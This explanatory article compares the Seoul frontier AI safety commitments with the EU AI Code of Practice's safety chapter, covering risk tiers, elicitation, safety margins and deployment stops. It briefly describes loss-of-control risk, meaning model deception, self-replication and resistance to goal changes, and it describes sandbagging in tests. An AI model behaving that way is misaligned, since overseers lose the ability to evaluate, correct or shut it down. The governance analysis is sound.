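# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU Code's Safety and Security Chapter, Compared Duty by Duty

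## What are the Seoul commitments and the EU code, and how can they be compared?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. Sixteen companies made them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. In July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and its Safety and Security chapter ("the code" for short) covers much of the same ground in far more detail. Both texts concern the few most capable AI models. Both are based on the idea that a company should write down in advance how much risk it will accept from a model, test the model against that standard, and hold back if the model fails.

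The Seoul commitments and the EU code are different kinds of document, though. The commitments run to fewer than a thousand words and are not backed by any law. The code is forty pages long, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments co-hosted the Seoul summit, which followed a first international meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They announced the commitments on the summit's opening day. The UK government published the official text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42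 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government added more organisations to the list on 7 February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, has a plain-text copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), that predates this change and lists the original sixteen.

In the preamble to the Seoul commitments, the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, in France. Such a framework is a standing document on how a company assesses and limits severe risks. Under the preamble, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" as long as they publish updates and give their reasons.

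The preamble then lists eight best practices that the companies commit to implement. They commit to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and to give third parties incentives to find and report flaws. They also commit to provide tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio or images, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they promise to work toward sharing information, to prioritise research on societal risks, and to build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

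The core of the text is eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". Outcome 1, on managing risk, takes up five of them:

- Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of a model across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Under paragraph II, they set thresholds, meaning the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes to them.
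- Paragraph III covers how they will choose and apply mitigations, which are measures that lower a risk.
- Paragraph IV covers what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case they commit not to develop or deploy it at all.
- Under paragraph V, they keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

Outcome 2, on internal accountability, consists only of paragraph VI, in which companies commit to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to keep their governance under review. Outcome 3 covers transparency. In paragraph VII, companies commit to tell the public how they are implementing the earlier paragraphs, with exceptions, and to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they commit to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks and Frameworks.

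A closing note to the Seoul commitments defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. The commitments don't define "severe" or name any particular danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Each company decides whether a model counts as frontier AI and whether it has crossed a threshold.

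### The law behind the code

The code is hard to understand without the AI Act, the EU regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Among other things, the Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those whose models carry systemic risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant articles as they now stand.

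Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also place a model in the class if it decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Because "most advanced" is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By mid-2025 GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already in the class, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

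The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission also keeps a public list of the models in the class.

The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities and the Seoul definition of frontier AI have almost the same wording. Under the Seoul commitments, each company applies the definition to itself, whereas the Act adds a numerical threshold, a deadline for notification and a public authority that can overrule the company.

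A systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. This definition is broader and more legalistic than the Seoul phrase "severe risks". It clearly covers harm to fundamental rights, which a company could reasonably have left out of its Framework under the Seoul commitments.

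Article 55 contains the four extra duties. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track, document and report serious incidents, without undue delay, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
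- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They bind every provider of such a model, but signing the code is optional. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists, and a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The four duties are vague. CSET remarked that it is unclear what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice, and the code exists largely to clarify this.

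According to the Commission, companies that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. They do not get a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a company following the code complies with the Act, although CSET wrote that they do. Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, and the code's own statement of objectives includes the point that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

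### The code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared in a multi-stakeholder process. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants took part. The code has three separately authored chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The full text of the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), carries the names of nine experts, including the working group chairs Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have since confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate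 compliance. Nine of the sixteen original Seoul companies have signed the safety chapter, and one of them, xAI, signed only that chapter.

The chapter consists of ten Commitments, which divide into 32 Measures. Ten recitals come before them, and a glossary and four appendices follow.

Commitment 1 covers the Framework, which the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. Commitments 2 to 4 set out the assessment. A signatory identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and records a judgment on whether the risks are acceptable, called an acceptance determination. If they are not, it applies the safety mitigations of Commitment 5 and the security mitigations of Commitment 6 and starts the assessment again. The signatory must complete this full cycle at least before placing the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU, and again when certain later events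 cast doubt on the result. In between, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that it defines itself.

Commitment 7 requires a company to give the AI Office a Model Report on each model. Commitment 8 requires it to allocate responsibilities internally, and Commitment 9 requires it to report serious incidents. Commitment 10 covers record-keeping and public summaries.

Much of the detail is in the appendices. Appendix 1 names four risks that every signatory must assess for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also explains how to look for others. Appendix 2 defines a "similarly safe or safer model" as one that a company can judge to be no riskier than a suitable reference model. The company has fewer duties for such a model. Appendix 3 sets standards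 for testing, and Appendix 4 lists security measures, including the strength of the encryption.

The glossary also affects how strict the Measures are. "Including" introduces a minimum, so the items after it are not optional. "Best practice" means what providers accept as the best available method, and "state of the art" means going beyond that. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Seoul text uses "appropriate" and "best practices" without defining them. In the Code's recitals, signatories also recognise that all Measures should be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so a company that followed the letter of a Measure while defeating its purpose would have a weak claim to compliance.

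### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It changed nothing between Article 50 and Article 56(6), so the rules for deciding which models carry systemic risk and the four duties in Article 55 remain the same. The law firm CMS (2026) describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as "generally unchanged".

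The amendment deleted the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act (a binding decision that applies an EU law) and give it general validity across the Union. That power was in the older wording of Article 56(6), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in the Act, taking the utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and publish the result. According to Recital 41 of the amending regulation, codes of practice do not need formal approval because they "have limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity.

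Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 deals with this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes that have been assessed as adequate. It cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, but Article 55(2) was almost certainly intended. This slightly untidy drafting does not seem to alter the position of a company that has signed.

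The omnibus indirectly affected the code in one small way, by adding definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and the slightly larger "small mid-caps" to Article 3 of the Act. The code allows both kinds of company to give less detail in their Model Reports, and under its glossary any definition in Article 3 prevails.

### Matching the two texts

The table below pairs each Seoul paragraph with the closest provisions of the code. A pairing means only that the two deal with the same subject.

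| Seoul paragraph | Subject | Closest provisions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assessing risks across a model's life | Commitments 2 and 3; Measure 1.2; Appendix 3 |
| II | Thresholds for intolerable risk | Commitment 4 (Measure 4.1); Measure 1.1 |
| III | Choosing and applying mitigations | Commitments 5 and 6; Measure 1.1; Appendix 4 |
| IV | What happens when a model reaches a threshold | Commitment 4 (Measure 4.2) |
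| V | Continued investment in managing risk | Commitment 1 (Measure 1.3); Appendix 3.3 |
| VI | Internal accountability, roles and resources | Commitment 8; Measure 1.3 |
| VII | Public transparency, and more detail for trusted actors | Commitments 7 and 10; Measure 1.4 |
| VIII | Explaining the part that outsiders play | Commitments 1 and 7 (Measures 1.1, 7.2 and 7.4) |

Some pairs fit better than others. Paragraph VI and Commitment 8 are close even in wording. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, breaks it down into clear responsibilities, appropriate resources and a healthy risk culture, and the first two repeat what the companies promised at Seoul. (The report dates from October 2026 and works from the same three Measures, a sign that the 2025 wording is still the one in use.)

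Paragraph V and Measure 1.3 are the loosest match. Paragraph V is a promise to invest and to contribute to the science of AI risk, while Measure 1.3 is a duty to keep the Framework up to date and state of the art. The code's encouragement to advance the science appears only in a recital.

The code's Commitment 9 has no row because none of the eight Seoul paragraphs mentions incidents. The best practices in the Seoul preamble have no row either, because those that appear in the code are scattered across it. Protection for model weights, for example, falls under Commitment 6.

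### Five labels for the differences

Five labels cover what can happen to a duty between the two texts:

- Carried over: the code contains the same duty, and any change of wording makes no practical difference to what a company has to do.
- Strengthened: the code contains the duty in a form that demands more of the company or leaves it less discretion.
- Weakened: the code contains the duty in a form that demands less or leaves more discretion.
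- Dropped: the Seoul text contains a pledge with no counterpart in the code's Commitments, Measures or appendices. A mention in a recital is not enough, because in the recitals signatories only "recognise" things.
- Added: the code contains a duty with no counterpart in the Seoul text.

The labels cover only the content of each duty, not its legal force. If the labels also reflected the AI Act's legal backing, almost every shared clause would be labelled "strengthened", whether it had gained a deadline or lost half its scope.

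Many clauses still cannot be given a single label. A duty can change in whom it binds, what triggers it, how exact it is and who checks it, and it may become stronger in some of these respects and weaker in others. At Seoul, for example, the companies promised to publish their Frameworks, with some room to withhold sensitive details. A signatory of the code must give the AI Office unredacted access to its Framework within five business days of confirming it, and must do the same for every update. This makes the duty stronger in how exact it is and who checks it. The public, however, gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", so the duty is weaker in what triggers publication. Its scope has also narrowed, from all frontier models and systems to models with systemic risk under EU law.

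## How does each text decide how much risk is too much?

Under both texts, each company sets its own limit on risk and then checks whether its model exceeds it. The Seoul commitments cover this in paragraphs I and II, in fewer than 200 words. The code requires a signatory to follow set steps before reaching a conclusion, leave room for error, and justify the result to the AI Office. The Seoul companies said they should consult their home governments about the limit, but the code does not require this.

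### Which risks a company must assess

The Seoul text does not define "severe risks", so a company could write a Framework about biological weapons and cyberattacks, ignore the manipulation of voters, and still keep its promise. Under paragraph I, companies studying a risk should consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their mitigations work against foreseeable use and misuse, but they still choose which risks to study.

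Under Measure 2.1 of the code, a signatory must assess the four named risks, which the code calls "specified systemic risks", even if it believes that its model poses none of them. Samwald and colleagues define them as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks come from models that enable attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by making them much easier for malicious people to obtain.
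- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception by the model, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might contribute by finding software flaws automatically or by letting attackers run many more operations at once.
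- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the five kinds of harm in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It has to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which range from major accidents and loss of privacy to the concentration of power, non-human welfare and child sexual abuse material. It then looks at whether each risk might come from a capability, a propensity (a tendency of the model, such as making things up) or an affordance (something about the model's situation, such as its access to tools or its number of users).

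A risk from this longer list counts only if it meets the rest of the Act's definition, including the condition that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. This could exclude many risks. For instance, a company might find that its model discriminates against some job applicants but conclude that the risk isn't systemic because much weaker models do the same.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the code's list of four risks as a compromise. According to the paper, the code's negotiators disagreed about whether "systemic risk" should mean mainly extreme dangers or should cover fundamental rights with equal concern. The paper notes that the four risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns. Fundamental rights appear among them only in a limited way, under harmful manipulation.

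The code's wider search brings rights back in, but a signatory has more freedom in how it judges risks to them. It must define measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks. For any other risk, it may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It therefore has to measure its model against a scale for biological weapons, though it may be able to judge a threat to privacy without one. On the choice of risks, the code is still stricter than the Seoul text, under which a company could leave privacy out altogether.

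### The steps of an assessment

For each risk it has identified, a signatory of the code develops scenarios that describe how the harm might come about. The company decides how many to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the result is appropriate for the risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) to show what a Framework under the code might look like. In one of the example's cyber scenarios, an AI system studies a power grid's control systems and coordinates simultaneous attacks on several substations, which leaves major cities without power for more than a week.

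Commitment 3 then requires the company to analyse each risk. The company first gathers information that doesn't depend on the particular model, from sources such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts of computing trends and interviews with experts or members of the public. This information helps the company design its tests.

The tests, which the code calls model evaluations, must be at least state of the art. They must include open-ended testing, in which people explore the model's behaviour freely, because a fixed list of questions can only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. Appendix 3 also requires the company to put real effort into elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts, or giving it tools and more computing time. The company must at least match the elicitation skills of the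 people who would misuse the model in its scenarios. It must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test.

Next, the company carries out risk modelling, using the scenarios and all the information gathered so far to work out how a scenario could become real. Finally, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Under the code, it may express this estimate as a probability distribution, a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". A company can therefore complete this step without producing a figure that outsiders could check.

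The steps don't have to follow a strict sequence. In its review of the code, CSET explained that the findings of risk modelling should shape the tests, and that what the company learns after release should affect the risk analysis.

The Seoul companies promised to assess risks and to consider certain factors, including the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". They did not promise to write scenarios, estimate how likely a harm is, or seriously try to elicit a model's capabilities. A company that ran a few standard tests with simple prompts could reasonably claim to have kept paragraph I but would fall well short of the Code's Commitment 3.

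### Monitoring after release

Paragraph I of the Seoul text covers a model's whole life, presumably including the time after release, but it names only stages before release.

Measure 3.5 of the code makes monitoring after release a separate duty, which lasts from the day a company places a model on the market until the company retires it. The company must collect information on what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. If the company also runs products built on the model, such as a chatbot, it must monitor the model inside those products.

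The Measure lists eleven methods that signatories must consider, though they don't have to use them all. These include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and searching malware collections and public forums for evidence of how people use the model. A company that hides its model's chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) from outsiders may need to examine them itself. Signatories must also give independent external evaluators free access to most models.

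Under the EU Code, a company must update its Model Report and repeat the full assessment when it has reason to believe that its original justification for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. This could happen if a model passed its cyber tests but criminals later found a way to automate break-ins with it that no tester had tried. The Code considerably strengthens a duty already present in the Seoul commitments. Paragraph II of the Seoul text commits companies to monitor how close a model or system is to breaching a threshold, but it specifies no methods for doing so and no event that requires a new assessment.

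### Seoul thresholds and the code's tiers

A Seoul threshold marks the limit of tolerable risk, while a systemic risk tier in the Code corresponds to a level of risk that may still be acceptable. For each tier, the Framework must describe in general terms the safety and security mitigations the company would need once a model reaches that tier. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

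The two texts differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because a company may also go past a Seoul threshold if its mitigations are good enough. But the code doesn't require a company to mark any tier as intolerable. Measure 4.1 requires tiers, a method for using them and a justification of that method. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists "unacceptable risk thresholds" among the code's requirements, but Measure 4.1 doesn't include them.

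The tiers themselves have to meet three conditions.

The Code requires companies to base their risk tiers on what the model can do, though they may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of risk. A Seoul threshold can be based on safeguards alone, or on the setting where the model is used. A company could therefore call a very dangerous model safe because of the filters around it, even though filters can fail, which the Code does not allow.

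They must be measurable, which is close to what the Seoul text requires of thresholds.

At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. A company whose model has already reached the top tier must therefore add a higher one and decide, before a model reaches that tier, how it would respond. METR notes in its draft that companies whose models have already reached its example tier for biological and chemical weapons need a second one.

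The code contains no tiers, so the examples come from others who have tried to write them, such as METR. METR's example tier for cyber offence begins when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Its tier for biological and chemical weapons refers to attacks that kill more than 100 people.

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of its Framework under the code. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. In the second cyber tier, a model gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In the third, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also includes a harm threshold,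 which is a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

OpenAI defines its tiers mostly in words. The company relies on tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but the public document doesn't give those scores. METR's eight-hour tier is much easier for an outsider to check, but that doesn't make it a good measure of danger. METR warns that benchmark scores don't map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. A company can meet the requirement that tiers be measurable by choosing something easy to count that is only loosely related to the harm.

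Harmful manipulation is the hardest case. Measure 4.1 lets a company replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four specified ones. Manipulation is one of the four, so a signatory needs a measurable tier for it. OpenAI's public summary has none. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after deployment may deal with these risks better than testing before it. It says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but doesn't include manipulation. OpenAI's argument has some merit, since the damage from an influence campaign depends heavily on how many people it reaches. But the code has no exception for a specified risk that is difficult to measure. On the public wording, OpenAI hasn't yet met this part of the code, though its full Framework, which goes to the AI Office, may contain more. METR also left its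 manipulation tier blank for companies to fill in, which suggests that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI.

Under the code, a signatory must decide whether each risk is acceptable and also whether the "overall systemic risk" is. The Seoul text doesn't require the second judgment. A company has to consider the total even if its model comes close to the limit on several risks without crossing any of them. The code doesn't prescribe a method for adding risks together. One example METR collected is a ceiling on a particular outcome from any cause, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

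### The safety margin

Because test results never measure danger exactly, signatories of the code must apply their criteria with a safety margin that accounts for three sources of uncertainty.

The risk itself may change. A model can become more capable after its assessment, for instance because someone connects it to better tools.

The assessment may be wrong, and the code gives the example of under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out abilities that a model has. A company should also look at how accurate similar assessments were in the past.

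The mitigations may fail. People may find ways around a filter, switch it off or subvert it.

The Seoul commitments do not require a safety margin. A company may build one into its thresholds, but it can fully meet paragraph II by comparing a raw test score with its threshold. The Code's safety margin is probably the most important change to how companies judge risk.

Some Seoul companies were already allowing for uncertainty. METR's draft notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, as a precaution, treated their models as possibly having reached the biological risk threshold. According to OpenAI's summary, the company regards a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The code requires every signatory to make some allowance of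 this kind.

But the code doesn't fix the size of the margin. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the company works out what that means.

### An invented example

The company, test and numbers in the following example are made up to show how the two texts can lead to different judgments of the same result.

To test whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a company asks it 200 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. The company's Framework sets the limit at 60% correct. Above that, the company believes the model would be a real help to a novice and would need stronger safeguards. The model scores 52%.

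The company also has records of its three previous models. After each release, people found better prompts and tools that raised the model's score on the same test above the company's own result, by 4, 7 and 10 percentage points.

| | Seoul commitments | The code |
|---|---|---|
| The line | Threshold at 60% | Second tier begins at 60% |
| Measured score | 52% | 52% |
| Allowance for under-elicitation | None required | 7 points (the average past gain) or 10 points (the largest) |
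| Figure to compare with the line | 52% | 59% or 62% |
| Result | Threshold not breached, with 8 points to spare | Tier not reached with the smaller allowance, reached with the larger one |

Under the Seoul text, the company can conclude that the model hasn't breached the threshold and release it with its existing safeguards. It should monitor the 8-point gap, but it has no duty to check whether the gap is real.

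Under the code, the answer depends on a choice left to the company. If the company allows for the largest past gain, it must treat the model as having reached the second tier. It can still release the model if the safeguards for that tier are in place and it can justify the remaining risk. Otherwise the risk is not acceptable, and the company may not proceed until it has fixed the problem and assessed the model again.

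If the company uses the average gain instead, the model stays just below the line. This would be hard to defend because the one-point margin is smaller than the test's standard error, which is about 3.5 points for a score of 52% on 200 questions. The margin also leaves almost no room for the other two uncertainties, later improvements and failing mitigations. The company would have to explain its reasoning in the Model Report, which must include details of its safety margins, and the AI Office could see that the larger allowance would have changed the result.

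The example favors the Seoul text because it assumes the same measured score in both cases. The code's elicitation rules would probably have raised the score above 52%.

### Forecasting the next tier

Under Measure 1.1 of the code, a company must also estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and forecasts it has produced with other companies. In METR's template, companies give three dates per risk, at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

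In the invented example, suppose each of the last two models scored 11 points more than the one before. If the trend continued, the next model would score 63% and pass the line even without any allowance for error. The company would have to write down when it expects to have that model, so both it and the AI Office would have some idea of how long it has to prepare the safeguards.

The code requires forecasts, which the Seoul commitments do not. The Seoul promise to monitor how close a model is to a threshold covers only models that already exist or are in training, and it contains no dates. Under the code, a company's estimates need only cover what it can "reasonably foresee", and it need only use "best efforts" to gather information for them through monitoring after release. OpenAI's public summary contains no such estimates, although the Framework it gives to the AI Office must include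 them.

### What the code dropped from paragraph II

Paragraph II of the Seoul text has three provisions on thresholds with no real equivalent in the code. All three use "should", so they were fairly weak promises, but a company that ignored them would have been expected to explain why.

The Seoul companies said that trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", should have input into their thresholds. At the end of the summit, the UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate mitigations. The companies could therefore expect governments to have views on where the thresholds should be set.

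The code's closest provision is Measure 1.1, point (2)(d), which requires the Framework to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from external actors, including governments, influences the company's decision to proceed with a model. The results of independent external evaluations are excluded because other provisions cover them. This falls short of the Seoul promise in two ways. It applies to the decision to proceed rather than to the setting of risk tiers, and a government could influence either one without the other. It also requires only a description, so a company that consults nobody can comply by saying so. Under Measure 7.2, the company must address the same point for each model, and it can give the same answer.

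Public bodies have a role earlier in the process, when a signatory identifies risks. The signatory must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission's scientific panel and any initiatives the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. This affects which risks the signatory studies, but the signatory still decides how much of each risk to accept.

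The AI Office sees the tiers after the company has written them, and it isn't the home government of most of these companies. Mistral AI was the only one of the sixteen original Seoul companies headquartered in the EU. An American signatory of the code has to justify its tiers to a European regulator but has no duty to discuss them with the US government. It may still do so. OpenAI says that, where appropriate, its risk assessment incorporates feedback from the US government, the European Commission and others.

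The Seoul companies also said that thresholds should align with international agreements to which their home governments are party. They didn't name any, but the Biological Weapons Convention would be an obvious one for a threshold on biological weapons. The code has no equivalent provision. Its list of four specified risks takes "international approaches" into account, and under one recital companies may be able to rely on international standards. But if governments agreed on a shared threshold, Measure 4.1 would not expressly require signatories to adopt it.

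The last of the three is the promise to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. These would have let a reader without technical training understand what a company's threshold meant. Most people would find it hard to interpret "the model scores above 60% on a laboratory test" but would understand "the model talks a person with no scientific training through making a nerve agent."

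Two duties in the code partly show what an intolerable risk would look like. Measure 2.2 requires a company to write scenarios of how a harm might happen, but not to say at what point it would refuse to accept the risk. In the Model Report, a company must list reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. These conditions are the code's nearest equivalent to examples of intolerable situations, but they cover one model at a time, and the full report goes to the AI Office, not the public.

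The Seoul text also requires a company to explain how it decided on its thresholds, though describing the process would be enough. The code keeps this requirement and adds that a signatory must justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

### Companies still write their own criteria

One objection is that the code adds paperwork without changing who decides how much risk is acceptable. Companies set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, and they set their own tiers, margins and mitigations under the code. CSET acknowledged in 2025 that providers determine their own acceptable level of risk and that other people may have a different tolerance. A company could set its biological weapons tier at an attack that kills a thousand people, rather than the hundred in METR's example, because the code contains no number that would rule this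 out.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, accepts that the code requires companies to justify their criteria, but argues that it lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification and how much justification to give. Some of these decisions look technical but are choices about values.

One of Martino Lena's examples is directly relevant to safety margins. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused a request, which could mean either that it was unable to help or that it was unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, a cautious choice that makes it more likely to overestimate a dangerous capability than to miss one. OpenAI disclosed this choice to some extent, but nothing obliged the company to present it as a choice about which mistake is worse. A competitor could count refusals as failures and report a lower score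 on the same test.

This makes companies hard to compare. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, found in its October 2026 report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that the existing requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document biological risks. Providers' methods, baselines and formats differ. If one company's model is in its second tier and another's is in its first, a regulator can't tell from the tiers alone which model is more dangerous. *Global AI Governance Overview* also says the code gives too little practical guidance on how to turn tiers and indicators into a working risk management system.

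Defenders of the code can reply that a company must now convince someone other than itself. Its choice of tiers must be "appropriate", which under the glossary depends on the systemic risk, not on what suits the company. It must also send its reasoning to the AI Office without redactions. Mätzler reports that the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing and evaluation of models, a job that had no counterpart under the Seoul commitments.

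CSET also argued in the code's favour that defining criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release, when commercial pressure is greatest. The code only partly prevents this, because companies may update their Frameworks and the code doesn't prohibit raising a tier while a model is in development. An update must include a changelog describing how and why the Framework changed, and the company must give the AI Office access to it. The Seoul companies also promised to explain changes, and to do so publicly.

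Companies still decide how much risk to accept, but under the EU code they must now justify their risk tiers in writing to the AI Office, which can challenge them. How much this matters depends on whether the office is willing to tell a company that it has set its limit in the wrong place. The code gives the office grounds for doing so, mainly the word "appropriate", but no benchmark for judging a tier. The first requests may have asked companies to explain their tiers, but rejecting a tier would be a much bigger step.

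Even most critics don't want the regulator to set the tiers. Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards too optimistic because the technology moves so fast. He proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which companies make judgment calls. Companies would have to report what they decided at each point, so that the AI Office could spot outliers. GovAI recommends that companies use a standard format to report how much a model helps with biological tasks, and that they tie each capability threshold to a named response. The code already requires something similar for thresholds, but only a "high-level description" of the mitigations for each tier.

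## Did the promise not to develop or deploy survive?

A limit on risk is only useful if a company stops when its model goes past it. At Seoul the companies promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy such a model at all. Although the code has no matching sentence, most of the promise survives in it. Under Measure 4.2, a company may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, so a company that never finds them acceptable can never go on. But the code sets no point at which the company must give the model up.

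### What the companies promised in paragraph IV

In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, Paragraph IV commits companies to set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" when a model's risks meet or exceed the thresholds. These processes must allow further development and deployment only if the company assesses that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after mitigation, would stay below the thresholds. As a last resort, if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

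The ordinary rule only obliges companies to write down a process that they "intend" to follow. In paragraph VI they commit to follow the earlier paragraphs, which presumably means following the process, not just writing it down. But the last resort is the only part of paragraph IV in which the companies directly promise what they will or won't do with a model.

The words "at all" could mean "ever", or they could mean "even in a limited form", such as a release to a few vetted customers. The second meaning fits better because the ban is conditional, and a company may resume if somebody invents a mitigation that works. The last resort is therefore a total stop of unknown length, which doesn't oblige a company to delete a model or abandon it for good.

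The last resort also fits awkwardly with thresholds based on what a model can do, which most companies use, because filtering a model's outputs doesn't change what the model can do. Read literally, the last resort would apply to every model that crossed such a threshold, whatever filters the company added. Paragraph II avoids this result because it defines a threshold in terms of risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The company itself therefore judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

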